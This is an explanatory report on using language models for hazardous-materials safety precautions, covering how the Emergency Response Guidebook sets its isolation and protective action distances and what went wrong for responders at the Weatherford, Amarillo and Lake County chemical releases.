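# Language models as a source of safety precautions for emergency responders, and how experts check them

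## Hazardous-materials response and what a language model could do in it

Hazardous-materials (hazmat) response is the work of protecting people, property and the environment when a dangerous substance escapes, such as gas from a road tanker, acid from a drum or smoke from a burning warehouse. Much of this work is giving precautions, the instructions that keep responders and the public from harm, such as how far to hold people back, what breathing equipment to wear, or what not to put on a fire. Firefighters and police officers usually have to decide on the first precautions within minutes, before any specialist arrives. They have long relied on printed guides, databases and experts on the telephone. Some now also ask language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it from patterns learned in very large collections of text. Whether that is wise depends largely on what the work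 involves and where responders run into difficulty, and a recent tanker leak illustrates both.

### From the emergency call to the first protective actions

On the evening of 12 November 2025, a driver parked a tanker of anhydrous ammonia at a Holiday Inn Express in Weatherford, Oklahoma, and noticed a leak from a manway cover, a hatch for inspectors, on the underside of the tank. Anhydrous ammonia is a toxic, corrosive gas that is shipped as a liquid under pressure. *Airgas Hazardous Material Cargo Tank Leak*, a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, puts the start of the leak at about 9:16 p.m. The driver tried to stop it but failed, and the tank, which was about 58% full, emptied. The gas injured 74 people, four of them critically. Officials received the report at around 9:58 p.m., according to *Update on Weatherford Ammonia Leak* by the local radio station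 KECO. If both times are right, ammonia had been escaping for about forty minutes before the response began.

The people who answer emergency calls make the earliest decisions, and they first have to work out that the incident involves chemicals. Karlsson and Gyllencreutz (2023), in *Situation awareness of emergency response centre personnel during chemical incidents*, interviewed 12 staff at Swedish emergency call centres. The staff listen for trigger words such as leakage or a strange smell, ask whether the caller can see orange warning signs on a lorry, and look the substance up while crews are on the road. One dispatcher recalled a chlorine leak at an ice-hockey stadium where the callers were too shocked to mention that gas was still escaping, and the operator took 20 to 30 seconds to ask about it. When nobody can name the substance, dispatchers plan for the worst case and scale down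 later. Operators also give the public its first precautions, telling people to move away, pay attention to the wind direction, and leave the injured for people with the right equipment. The sample is small, but mistakes at this stage are dangerous in any country. Karlsson and Gyllencreutz cite an ammonia release in Illinois that call-centre staff passed on as a car fire, so several responders drove into the gas unaware.

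Crews who reach the scene work from the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration's (PHMSA's) *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), the official North American manual for the first minutes of a hazmat transport incident. The US transport department developed it jointly with the Canadian and Mexican transport authorities. The Guidebook defines the initial response phase by tasks rather than a fixed number of minutes. In this phase, responders confirm what the substance is, begin protecting people and securing the area, and ask for qualified help.

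The crew identifies the material from a distance, approaching from upwind and uphill and reading the UN number, a four-digit code on placards and shipping papers, through binoculars if necessary. The number is a better guide than the hazard class on the same placard, because the class can depend on which rules apply. Ammonia's number is 1005. According to NOAA's *United Nations/North American Number Datasheet* for ammonia, US rules class domestic shipments as a non-flammable, non-poisonous gas, with a separate inhalation-hazard provision, while international rules class it as a poison gas.

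UN1005 leads to Guide 125, a two-page guide to ammonia and other toxic or corrosive gases, and then to the distance tables. For a large ammonia spill from a highway tanker, the initial isolation distance is a radius of 150 metres. *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*, the technical report behind such numbers, reserves that zone for people directly involved in the response. People should evacuate or shelter indoors within the protective action distance, which is longer and extends downwind. By day it ranges from 0.4 kilometres in a high wind to 0.8 in a low one, and at night from 0.6 to 1.8, because calm night air disperses vapour less. All these figures assume a load of 20,000 to 25,000 kilograms. In Weatherford, officials ordered people out of about one square mile, an area with three hotels and two assisted living centres.

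The incident commander makes these choices, is in charge of the response, and answers for what responders do. At Weatherford, the city's emergency management office took command. A commander also decides who may go near the leak and what they wear. Guide 125 specifies self-contained breathing apparatus (SCBA), which supplies clean air from a tank, and chemical protective clothing that the manufacturer recommends for the job. A police uniform offers almost no protection against chemicals, and a firefighter's ordinary gear offers only limited protection.

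That gap in equipment makes rescue the hardest decision. The first responders at the hotel met people in respiratory distress coming out of the building, the city's emergency manager said in remarks CBS News reported. The plume limited immediate access, according to police quoted in ABC News' *Dozens hospitalized after ammonia leaks from tanker truck* (2025). Under the Guidebook, a firefighter with SCBA and ordinary gear may be able to make a quick trip in and out, at the risk of injury or death, and the incident commander should order it only for an overriding benefit such as an immediate rescue or closing a valve. Sometimes responders have to wait. After a 2023 tanker crash at Teutopolis, Illinois, in which five people died, they held back until the ammonia cloud had thinned enough to enter, according to Chemistry World's *Seven others hospitalised after traffic incident released 15,000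 litres of anhydrous ammonia*.

Calls for specialist help should start early, alongside the other response tasks. PHMSA advises calling the responder's own organisation first, then the emergency number on the shipping paper, then a national advice line. Specialist teams take longer to arrive than advice by phone. About 50 responders reached the Weatherford scene within the first hour, but the supporting hazmat team belonged to Oklahoma City, some 70 miles away. In rural areas such a team may be hours away, and some responders may have the Guidebook as their only resource, as Robert Burke wrote in *2024 Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024).

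Information remains uncertain throughout a response. The morning after the leak, the police chief told CBS News that crews had stopped it, but the NTSB later found that it continued until the tank was empty. Local officials counted 300 to 500 affected residents, while federal investigators counted 500 to 1,000 evacuees. A commander has to make decisions using information this unreliable, and any model the commander consulted would have no better information.

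### What responders consult

The 2024 Guidebook is the current edition, and PHMSA's *Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG)* page also offers it as a phone app and a web version. PHMSA has distributed more than 18 million free copies of the Guidebook over the years. Revisions normally come every four years, with corrections in between if someone finds a serious mistake, so users should check for updates about every six months. The advice line CHEMTREC was still teaching the 2024 edition in May 2026 (CHEMTREC, *Emergency Response Guidebook*, 2026).

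PHMSA designed the Guidebook for use on roads and railways and warns that it may have limited value at fixed sites. The Guidebook leaves out the physical and chemical properties of substances. If more than one hazardous material is involved, responders should telephone at once instead of using the lookup chart. *Initial Response Phase*, a course page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, cautions that the Guidebook is no substitute for training or sound judgment.

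Responders can also consult a safety data sheet, the supplier's document on a single product's properties and handling. The 2024 Guidebook still lists it as one way to identify a hazard. Some official checklists, such as NWCG's *Hazmat Incident Operations* for wildland firefighters, keep the older name, material safety data sheet. CAMEO Chemicals, an online database hosted by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, now includes the 2024 distances. Users can enter a location, spill size, time of day and wind direction to see the zones on a map.

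US responders who want to speak to a person can call CHEMTREC or one of three similar services at any hour, and Canadian responders can call CANUTEC, a government centre staffed by professional scientists. These services can also contact the shipper or manufacturer. Poison centres advise on exposed patients. The 2024 Guidebook lists a single nationwide US number for them, and the Swedish operators use their own national centre for the same purpose.

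*Responding to A Hazardous Materials Incident in Nepal* (Phuyal and Shrestha, 2025) describes responders who depend on free tools like the Guidebook, although many of their colleagues have never heard of these tools or been trained to use them. A model that answers plain questions might help most in such places, but they also have the fewest people able to spot a wrong answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

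Jim Brown, explaining the technology to firefighters, describes language models as neural networks that learn from enormous libraries of text to predict and generate human-like language. Based on the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is finished. Developers train the model further so that it gives useful replies to questions. Many systems also use retrieval, which means looking up passages in a chosen set of documents and giving them to the model before it answers.

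Nothing in that loop checks whether a statement is true. The Guidebook alone supports several endings to a sentence that begins "For an ammonia leak, isolate the area for at least": 30 metres for a small spill, 60 for a large spill from a farm nurse tank, 150 for a highway tanker, and 300 for a rail car. All of them read equally well, but each is wrong for the other containers. A model trained on all four can give the nurse-tank distance for a highway tanker in the same assured tone it would use for the correct one. Retrieval reduces the danger because it may put the right row in the model's input, but the model still has to pick that row and copy it accurately.

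True statements can also lead to errors. The NTSB describes ammonia vapour as lighter than air, while Guide 125 warns that vapours from liquefied gas are at first heavier than air and spread along the ground. Both are correct, because the NTSB is describing the gas itself and Guide 125 is describing the cold cloud from a fresh leak. Advice that people at ground level are safe because ammonia rises would sound scientific but could kill someone.

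### Four roles, and two settings

How much of this matters depends on what the responder asks the model to do. The simplest task is finding an approved passage. A responder types "ammonia tanker, night, light wind" and the model returns a row from the Guidebook, word for word. It may return the wrong row, but it writes none of the guidance itself, and anyone with the book can check the result in seconds.

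Summarising a passage is riskier because the summary may leave something out. Guide 125 recommends water spray to reduce vapour or divert the cloud, and right beside that it forbids directing water at the spill or the source of the leak. A summary that kept the recommendation but omitted the prohibition would contain no false sentence, yet its reader could still direct water at the spill or the leak.

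Combining several sources is also a problem because approved sources conflict. The Guidebook sets an isolation distance of 100 feet for a small ammonia spill, while the wildland firefighters' checklist sets 150 feet for any single drum or bag. Someone has to decide which distance applies. A model that merges the two sources makes that decision, and its output may not mention it.

A language model could also write a new precaution for a situation no approved page covers. For example, responders may have to decide at ten at night whether two assisted living centres a mile downwind should evacuate, which would take frail residents through the open air, or shut the windows and stay. The Guidebook gives considerations but no answer for those buildings. Because a checker has no passage to compare with the model's advice, the checker needs a subject-matter expert, someone qualified by training and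 experience to judge it. Such experts are usually unavailable in the first minutes.

The same task also carries different risks during planning and at the scene. Firehouse describes a fire officer asking ChatGPT for an operating procedure on lithium-ion battery fires and receiving three pages within 90 seconds, then asks whether the officer can trust them. An officer who is planning has days to find out. FireRescue1 recommends using ChatGPT to draft training material, then checking the draft for accuracy. At the scene, responders have only a few minutes both to check the answer and to deal with the gas cloud. Planning is safer, but if review misses a mistake in a written procedure, crews may follow it for years.

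### The hope of speed and the fear of a confident mistake

Rick Edinger and Gregory Noll make the practitioners' case for AI in Fire Engineering's *Hazmat Response and Artificial Intelligence*. Both have some fifty years in emergency response; Edinger chairs the US technical committee on standards for hazmat responders, and Noll has co-written nine textbooks. In the mid-1990s, a hazmat team's researcher often worked with three or four reference books open at once, following a "rule of threes" that called for consulting at least three sources, because no single one was best and they sometimes contradicted each other. Disks and then phone apps replaced the books. Edinger and Noll argue that finding data is now quick but validating and applying it is still slow, and that AI could do the synthesis. They imagine an application that draws on thousands of chemical databases, live weather, local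 maps and established decision methods, including Noll's eight-step process, and produces objectives for the incident plan in under a minute.

The idea is attractive and the need is real, but the article's evidence is weak. Its list of future uses, from early warning to robots, came from ChatGPT in 20 seconds, and when Edinger and Noll asked the technology incident-specific questions, they got only general replies. Models have improved a great deal since and will now answer such questions in detail, so the concern is now whether the details are right. Under the rule of threes, a researcher with three books open can see where they conflict, but a single smooth answer built from the same three may hide the conflict. The answer also still has to be validated, which is the slow step Edinger and Noll complain of.

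The opposite fear is that responders will act on a confident error. A wrong distance from a model looks just like a right one, and people under pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In *Are We Training Firefighters or AI Dependents?* (2025), Gregory McComb is concerned more with competence than with chemical mistakes. McComb warns that new firefighters who let AI write their narratives, interpret policies and prepare them for exams may never develop the critical thinking the work requires, and recommends that chiefs set clear expectations about when to use it. The two concerns are connected because the last check on a bad precaution at the scene is a firefighter who knows enough to doubt it.

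## How the Emergency Response Guidebook sets its safe distances

The official protective action distance for a small chlorine cylinder leaking at night is 0.9 miles. Analysts at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago, got it from simulated accidents, a health threshold and a decision about how many of those accidents the distance should cover. They did not measure where the air stops being dangerous. Anyone who marks a model's answer against the Guidebook, for example by counting half a mile as wrong, is relying on those choices.

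### From a UN number to a distance

The Guidebook's yellow pages list materials by UN number, and its blue pages list them by name. Both give a three-digit guide number for each material. The orange pages contain the guides, with hazards on the left-hand page and the response on the right. A responder who has neither the number nor the name checks the placard, then the shape of the railcar or trailer, and if neither helps, uses Guide 111, which covers unidentified cargo.

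Green highlighting in either index marks substances that are toxic by inhalation or give off toxic gas in water. For these, the responder also needs the distance tables in the green pages. Table 1 gives separate distances for small spills (up to 208 litres, or 55 US gallons, roughly one drum) and large spills, by day and by night. If one ID number covers several names and the responder cannot tell which applies, PHMSA advises using the largest distances. Six common gases, including chlorine and ammonia, have a separate Table 3 for large spills, where the distances also depend on the container and the wind. If a tank is on fire, the evacuation distance in the orange guide takes priority, because the fire or an explosion may be more dangerous than the vapour.

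Chlorine is UN1017, which leads to Guide 124. CAMEO Chemicals' *UN/NA 1017* reproduces the 2024 distances. For a small spill, the initial isolation distance is 200 feet, and the protective action distance is 0.2 miles by day and 0.9 miles at night. For a rail tank car in a light wind, the isolation distance is 3,000 feet, and the protective action distance is 6.0 miles by day and "7.0+" miles at night, where the plus sign means that some weather can carry the gas farther. The area to protect is a square downwind of the spill, with sides equal to the protective action distance. Because that distance runs from 0.2 miles to more than 7 for chlorine, a fair test has to specify the container, the time of day and the wind, as with ammonia.

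### How Argonne produced the 2024 figures

*Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* documents the method. The analysts started with 160 single compounds, 19 mixtures and 38 generic entries, plus 82 materials that produce toxic gas in water. For each one, they drew up a shipment profile listing the types of container that carry it and how often each type has an accident or a leak. A typical gas profile includes rail cars holding 80,000 kilograms, road tankers holding 20,000 kilograms, and truckloads of fifteen cylinders. The analysts built separate profiles for chlorine and ammonia from studies of the supply chain.

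A computer model called CASRAM then generated up to a million imaginary releases per material. It drew the date, hour, place, container and size of each release at random, following the pattern of past incidents. About 88% of the releases took place in the United States and the rest in Canada and Mexico. The analysts sized each leak using the discharge fraction, the share of a container's capacity that escapes. A 17,000-gallon chlorine railcar that loses 240 gallons has a discharge fraction of 0.014. Small losses are common because most releases come from problems such as faulty valves. For pressurised railcars, federal records list 24 such leaks for every release in an accident.

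The next step was to work out how fast the chemical gets into the air. For a hole below the liquid line in a tank, the outflow in kilograms per second is

Q = 0.6 A ρ √(2(Pt − Pa)/ρ + 2gh)

where A is the area of the hole, ρ the density of the liquid, Pt − Pa the tank's pressure above that of the atmosphere, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of liquid above the hole. Chlorine and ammonia travel as liquefied gases, so up to about 30% of what comes out flashes into vapour at once. Fine droplets go with it, chilling the cloud and making it heavier than air. The rest falls to the ground and boils off.

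Weather decides what happens to the cloud. CASRAM used hourly observations from 1996 to 2015. On a sunny day, warm air rising from the ground mixes the gas through a layer between half a kilometre and four kilometres deep, whereas on a clear, still night the layer may be less than 100 metres deep. The same leak can produce concentrations a thousand times higher at night. For a steady leak that is no longer heavier than air, the model calculates the ground-level concentration as

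C = Q Ĉ / (√(2π) σ) × exp(−y²/2σ²)

Here Q is the rate at which the chemical enters the air, y is the distance to one side of the plume's centre line, and σ is the plume's sideways spread. Ĉ is the concentration added up across the plume's width, per unit of release rate, and it depends on the distance downwind and the weather. Doubling the release rate doubles the concentration everywhere. While the cloud is still heavy, a separate set of equations describes how it spreads wide and low.

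Argonne's report gives the number of US cities in the weather data as 105 on one page and 204 on another, while the Guidebook mentions 120 cities across three countries. These discrepancies are probably left over from earlier editions, but they show that an official reference can contain mistakes too.

For four gases, including chlorine and ammonia, the analysts also subtracted what plants, soil and water absorb. They measured this by putting clover, spruce, grass and soil into nine-litre glass chambers with a little of the gas and tracking how fast the concentration fell. In some cases the correction shortened the large-spill distances by around 30%.

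### The health threshold and the percentile

To set a safe distance for each simulated release, the analysts need a concentration limit. From 1990 the Guidebook used ERPG-2, an industrial hygiene association's estimate of the level that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm, or symptoms that would stop them protecting themselves. For the 2024 edition, as for the four before it, the analysts prefer AEGL-2, a similar level set by a committee of government and private-sector scientists. Above this level, people, including children and others who are unusually sensitive, could suffer lasting harm or have trouble escaping. Where no final AEGL-2 exists, the analysts use ERPG-2, then an interim AEGL-2, then animal data.

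About two thirds of the chemicals have an AEGL value, and roughly a fifth have thresholds based on animal deaths. For the latter, the analysts take the concentration that kills half the test animals in an hour and divide it by 100. If the experiment lasted longer than an hour, they first multiply the concentration by the square root of the experiment's length in hours. For example, a gas that kills half the rats at 400 parts per million (ppm) over four hours would get a one-hour figure of 800 ppm and a threshold of 8 ppm. The conversion is cautious, but the result is much less certain than a reviewed human guideline. The cut-off for new AEGL values was July 2019, so the thresholds are also older than the date on the cover.

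The safe distance for one simulated release is the farthest point downwind at which the concentration still exceeds the threshold. The analysts group the releases by size (small or large) and time (day or night). They then take the 90th percentile of the safe distances in each group, the level used since the 1993 edition, and round it to get the published distance. For Table 3, they do the same within each combination of container and wind speed.

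Initial isolation distances are based on a higher threshold, the concentration that kills half the test animals. After several serious accidents, including the 2005 chlorine release at Graniteville, South Carolina, many of these distances looked too short to the analysts. Since 2008 the isolation distance for a gas has been at least 15% of its daytime protective action distance, and for most gases it is now set by this minimum.

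### Chlorine, worked through

Argonne's report gives the full range of distances, in miles, for small chlorine spills. The figures come from the 2020 analysis, which used the same statistical method.

| Share of simulated releases covered | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 1.08 |
| 99% | 0.88 | 1.46 |

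Rounding the 90% row up to the next tenth of a mile gives 0.2 and 0.9 miles, the distances in the 2024 edition. The isolation distance also fits, since 15% of 0.18 miles is 143 feet and the next step on the Guidebook's scale is 200 feet.

Ammonia is far less toxic than chlorine. *Protective Action Distance Estimation in the Emergency Response Guidebook* (2019), a set of slides by Argonne analyst David Brown, gives lethal concentrations of 7,338 ppm for ammonia and 293 ppm for chlorine, a ratio of 25 to 1. The safe distance for a small ammonia spill is 0.1 miles by day or night, according to CAMEO Chemicals' *UN/NA 1005*. For a leaking rail car in a light daytime wind, it is 1.0 mile for ammonia and 6.0 miles for chlorine.

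### What a 90th-percentile distance promises

For a given substance, size group and time of day, the concentration at the published distance would be below the threshold in nine out of ten simulated releases. This does not mean that 90% of the people nearby will be unharmed, or that the distance has a 90% chance of being enough for a particular leak. A crew that can see a tank torn open on a still night, for example, already knows that its incident is worse than most in the group.

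The distance is more than most incidents need. At night, half of small chlorine releases need less than a quarter of the published 0.9 miles. The remaining tenth can need far more than the published distance. By day, the most severe 1% need 0.88 miles or more, over four times the published daytime distance. Argonne's analysts accept this because a 99th-percentile rule would mean extreme overreaction to nearly every spill, and moving people is itself dangerous and costly. That seems a reasonable trade for a book meant to be used before anyone knows much about the incident. It is still a policy choice, and someone who puts more weight on rare disasters could use the same data to defend a longer distance.

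People outside the zone may still have irritated eyes and throats, because its boundary is based on AEGL-2, the threshold for serious harm.

PHMSA's instructions cover part of the remaining tenth. If a container loses its entire contents at once, responders should double both distances unless they have better information. They may also need longer distances when several large tanks leak, when a valley or tall buildings channel the plume, or when the temperature is above 30°C. Only technically qualified people should work out the adjustment, and the Guidebook gives no formula for it.

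### The Jack Rabbit II trials

For years, critics thought the distances were far too long. The Jack Rabbit II field trials then each released between about 4.5 and 17.7 tonnes of chlorine on the salt flats at Dugway, Utah. In almost all the trials, the peak concentration 11 kilometres (7 miles) downwind was well above AEGL-2, and critics began to say the distances were far too short. Brown addressed the dispute at a US transport department workshop on the Guidebook in June 2019.

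Brown first tested whether CASRAM could reproduce the measurements. In the largest trial, instruments recorded a peak of 106 ppm, while the model's highest one-minute average was 58 ppm. The measured and modeled figures were 22 and 21 ppm in another trial, and 0.3 and 9.8 ppm in a third. Brown found no systematic bias. The model was below the measured peak in six of the eight trials, including the three with the highest peaks. Part of that gap is expected, because a momentary peak is always at least as high as a one-minute average. Eight trials can rule out a gross error, but a moderate tendency to underestimate could easily go undetected.

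The second question was whether salt flats, which are almost perfectly smooth and have no plants to slow the cloud or absorb the gas, resemble the places where tankers crash. Brown re-ran the trials in the model with other kinds of ground. For the largest trial, the ten-minute average chlorine concentration at 11 kilometres fell from 41 ppm on the salt flats to 2.2 on flat, lightly vegetated land, 0.5 on low cropland and 0.11 in a suburb with many trees. Argonne's rule of thumb, a hundredth of the lethal concentration, would put chlorine's threshold at about 3 ppm for an hour. By that rough measure, the cloud is still dangerous at 11 kilometres only on the salt flats. At five kilometres, however, the concentration over cropland is still 14 ppm, so the guidebook's distances are hardly excessive.

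This is a good answer to the charge that the whole method had failed. A sudden loss of nearly a full tanker load is a severe case, and some severe cases are expected to exceed a 90th-percentile distance. The answer's weak point is that the trials measured the gas only over salt. The reassuring numbers for fields and suburbs come from the disputed model, whose absorption figures come from leaves in small glass chambers. Responders on bare desert or frozen ground have less reason to rely on those numbers.

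The distances did not grow afterwards. For a chlorine road tanker in a light daytime wind, the distance fell from 6.6 miles in the 2012 edition to 3.6 in 2016, when the analysts began to account for absorption by plants and soil, and to 3.5 in 2024. PHMSA's *2024 ERG HMEP Grants Conference* (2024) lists revised distances in Tables 1 and 3 among the new features, but for large chlorine spills the revisions since 2016 are slight and mostly downward. In the 2019 talk, Brown promised a full statistical comparison with the final trial data. In *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*, published in April 2025, Argonne's analysts still expect a major revision of the heavy-gas equations in response to Jack Rabbit II and a planned third series, and a later version of CASRAM will probably adopt it.

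### The Guidebook as an answer key

The Guidebook is therefore a strong reference for a narrow set of questions. Its tables assume road and rail containers and accidents, and they are meant for the initial phase, which Argonne's report puts at about 15 minutes. The model also assumes every plume travels in a straight line over level ground, although a heavy cloud can flow downhill regardless of the wind.

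Some entries cover a whole family of substances, and for these the analysts use the median distance among the chemicals that fit the description. Nine chemicals fit UN3389, a category of toxic and corrosive liquids, and four of them need a longer distance than the median for a large spill at night. Before 2008 the analysts used the longest distance, but they dropped that rule because it put so many entries above seven miles that the extreme substances no longer stood out.

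The orange guides are even more general, with about sixty guides covering more than 1,300 substances. Guide 174 covers certain gases that are either flammable or oxidising. It includes a warning that some of them will ignite, followed by a line saying the substance does not burn. Each line is right for some of the gases. An examiner who copied the whole page into the reference answer for a flammable gas would therefore include the false and dangerous claim that it does not burn. The orange and green pages can also give different distances for the same material, because the green distances are based only on toxicity and the orange ones allow for fire and explosion. Argonne plans to reconcile them in a future edition.

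The experts behind the Guidebook differ in emphasis on evacuation. PHMSA calls it the best protection if there is enough time, while Brown told the workshop that sheltering indoors is usually far safer. The argument for sheltering is that harm from many gases rises faster than concentration, roughly as Cⁿ × t, where C is the concentration, t is the exposure time and n is about 2 for ammonia. A house that halves the concentration but doubles the exposure time therefore halves the toxic load. A model that recommends sheltering could score lower when checked against the Guidebook's text, even though it agrees with Brown, an analyst who worked on the Guidebook's distances.

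Researchers have used the Guidebook to score models in a benchmark called ChEmREF. An examiner who checks distances against only the Guidebook's table can mark a more careful answer wrong, even though distances seem the easiest part to grade. Suppose a small chlorine leak begins half an hour before sunset. Table 1 counts that as day and gives 0.2 miles. The introduction to the tables warns that gas may travel much farther near sunset and that the night distance, 0.9 miles, may be the better choice.

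## Two chemical releases in which responders lacked good advice

Responders can look up a chemical only after someone realises that one is present. The first crews in Amarillo, Texas, in January 2017 thought they were going to a medical emergency, and those in Lake County, Illinois, in April 2019 thought they were going to a vehicle fire. Health investigators later questioned responders in both places, so their reports give a fairly detailed account of who knew what. Nobody used AI in either incident. The two cases show how dispatchers, training and telephone experts can fail, and so what a model would have to improve on.

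### Amarillo: phosphine in a family home

At about 5 a.m. on 2 January 2017, a 911 caller reported that people in a house were short of breath and losing consciousness. Crews first suspected carbon monoxide, but their air monitors found none. The Spokesman-Review reported that interviews with the family and a distinct odour in the house also suggested another cause, since carbon monoxide has no smell. Responders then learned that someone had treated the outside of the house several days earlier with a pesticide containing aluminium phosphide. This solid reacts with water and releases phosphine, a highly toxic gas. Humid air had started the reaction, and on 1 January someone had released more of the gas by trying to wash the pesticide away. Four children died and six other people went to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 children die in Texas gas poisoning; 6 others injured*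 (2017). A fire captain quoted in KTEM News' *Pesticide Reaction Kills Four Children in Texas Home* said that identifying the chemicals took a long time.

The city sent its hazmat team and closed off the area around the house. Later that day, the city asked the state health department for toxicological advice, and the department concluded from that conversation that the responders might have breathed phosphine too. Hall, Patel and colleagues (2018) describe the investigation that followed in *Phosphine Exposure Among Emergency Responders*. Three to five weeks after the incident, interviewers reached all 51 people who had worked at the scene, including police and animal welfare officers.

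Before they arrived, 38 of the 51 responders had heard that it was a medical emergency. Eleven had heard of possible carbon monoxide, ten of an unknown chemical and fewer than five of phosphine (some had heard more than one of these). Forty wore no respiratory protection. Seven of those 40 had new or worsening symptoms within a day, such as headache, burning eyes or trouble walking, and 15 received medical care, some only as a precaution. None of the 11 who wore protection reported symptoms. This difference would be expected with a toxic gas, but the numbers are small. Even if protection had made no difference, all seven people with symptoms would have come from the unprotected group about one time in six. Nobody measured how much phosphine each person breathed.

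Lack of training explains only part of this. Of the 40 responders with some emergency response training, 29 wore no protection, and none of the 11 untrained responders wore any. Only 14 of the unprotected responders gave a reason. Five had not known they needed protection or had not heard anyone tell them to use it, four had not known the contaminant was there, and four said that rescuing people mattered more. Two said the work did not require it, and one had no equipment.

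Amarillo was not unusual. Hall and colleagues cite a 2012 vinyl chloride release in New Jersey where 20 of 92 responders reported using the respiratory protection they needed. They also cite federal records of 1,275 responders who were hurt or fell ill at chemical releases between 2002 and 2012. About 46% of the firefighters among them had worn some respiratory protection, compared with 2.3% of ambulance staff and 1.4% of police. The records leave out responders who came to no harm, so they can't be used to judge how well the equipment works. Fortune (2026) reported that a reaction involving nitric acid released gas at a West Virginia plant in April 2026, and that the injured included seven ambulance workers who had responded to the leak.

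### Lake County: an ammonia cloud reported as a vehicle fire

Before dawn on 25 April 2019, a farm tractor was towing two 1,000-gallon nurse tanks, which farmers use to carry ammonia fertiliser, along a public road in Beach Park, Illinois. A worn hose coupling came unscrewed. The driver had left the valves open, according to the NTSB's *Anhydrous Ammonia Release from a Nurse Tank Trailer During Transport* (2022). Each tank had a safety valve rated to shut at a flow of 42 gallons a minute, but the pipework joining the two tanks limited the flow from each to about 25, so neither valve closed. About 650 gallons of ammonia escaped. As gas filled the cab, the driver jumped out and shouted to bystanders to call 911.

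*Anhydrous Ammonia Chemical Release* (Rispens, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes the health investigation. The timeline below combines its account and the NTSB's with two news sources, CBS News' *7 In Critical Condition After Beach Park Ammonia Spill, Including Firefighter* (2019) and the unofficial log of emergency dispatches in Arlington Cardinal's *HazMat Alert* (2019).

| Time | Event | Source |
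|---|---|---|
| About 4:20 a.m. | Ammonia begins to escape | NTSB |
| 4:24 | First caller reports a vehicle fire, a person on the ground, a strong smell and difficulty breathing | NTSB |
| About 4:25 | Dispatchers send crews to a vehicle fire with two people in the street who cannot breathe | Arlington Cardinal |
| About 4:35 | Firefighters wearing SCBA report an ammonia smell | Arlington Cardinal |
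| About 4:39 | Firefighters confirm a plume | Arlington Cardinal |
| 4:57 | Beach Park raises a hazmat alarm | Arlington Cardinal |
| 7:23 | Tanks empty, by the health investigators' account | Rispens and colleagues |
| About 10:00 | Officials lift the order to stay indoors | CBS News |

The NTSB disagrees with the 7:23 entry. In a study of the release published two years later, it estimated that the tanks emptied in 30 to 40 minutes, by about 5 a.m. If so, nearly all the ammonia was already in the air when the hazmat alarm went out, and only advice given in the first half hour could have kept the first responders out of the cloud at its worst.

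Two sheriff's officers were among the first to arrive. They saw what looked like smoke, got out of their cars and breathed in the chemical, according to the sheriff's statement reproduced in *Beach Park Hazmat Situation* (Gale, 2019). The gas was so strong that they had to retreat. A motorist who had driven into the same cloud told reporters that she had realised it was a chemical, not smoke, and had also called 911 (Firehouse, *IL Chemical Spill Critically Injures Firefighter*). Some later responders smelled ammonia, saw the white plume and backed off several blocks to put on SCBA before attempting rescues.

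Hospitals examined 83 people and admitted 14, seven of whom needed ventilators. Nobody died. Rispens and colleagues surveyed 38 responders who might have entered the plume. Eighteen had entered it, nine of them had symptoms within a day, and one needed a ventilator. Officials told residents within a mile to stay indoors, partly through automated phone calls. Orr, a member of the federal team, reports in the slides *Lake County, Illinois Ammonia ACE investigation* that the calls began several hours late and that many residents had not signed up for them. Orr also counted about 165 responders from agencies that had no shared means of communication.

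### From the scene to the poison centre to intensive care

The hospitals also lacked information. Nobody decontaminated patients at the scene, which for ammonia would have meant removing their clothes and rinsing their skin. Five of the six hospitals told investigators that they had heard too little from the scene, especially about the chemical involved and the number and condition of incoming patients. Hospital staff called the poison centre with the information they had, but the centre's recommendations were inadequate and incomplete, particularly on decontamination. Two hospitals decontaminated patients on arrival anyway. A third began only after five of its intensive care staff developed symptoms from ammonia vapour coming off patients' clothing.

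Rispens and colleagues do not quote the centre's advice, but official guidance suggests how it could have gone wrong. *Ammonia*, a US federal medical guideline, states that people exposed only to the gas pose no significant risk to staff outside the danger zone. But people whose clothes or skin carry liquid ammonium hydroxide, which forms when ammonia dissolves in water, can give off harmful vapour. A specialist who heard only "ammonia gas" could have read out the first statement accurately and still left the staff unprotected.

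The UK Health Security Agency's guidance, also called *Ammonia* (2024), instead begins with what to do. Anyone leaving a contaminated area should undress first, which works best within 15 minutes. Responders should then consider rinsing, whether the ammonia was liquid or gas. Carers must wear protective equipment if a patient still has chemical on the skin or clothes. The British guidance agrees that a patient who has only inhaled the gas poses very little risk, so the two documents barely differ on the chemistry. The British guidance is safer to read from when the caller does not know whether the clothes are wet.

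After the investigation, the poison centre reviewed how it passes on information and re-examined its ammonia guidelines. Investigators recommended standard hazmat training for 911 operators, shared dispatch systems, and joint exercises that include hospitals.

### Where a model might have helped

What follows is analysis rather than evidence, since nobody has replayed either incident with a model.

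The crews in Amarillo did not know they were dealing with phosphine. A model could not have detected the gas, but if the crews had told it that a whole household was ill, the carbon monoxide reading was zero and the house smelled odd, it might have suggested asking about pesticides. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Every model tested diagnosed difficult written poisoning cases with high accuracy, though some of the treatment advice was unsupported or too specific. However, the clues in a written case have already been collected, and collecting them was a large part of the task in Amarillo.

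A wrong guess could also have done harm. Rinsing with water was a sensible step for the Lake County patients, but in Amarillo it could have released more phosphine. According to the federal guideline *Phosphine*, phosphide on skin, hair or clothes can react with moisture to produce more of the gas. Responders in Amarillo brushed the family's animals without wetting them.

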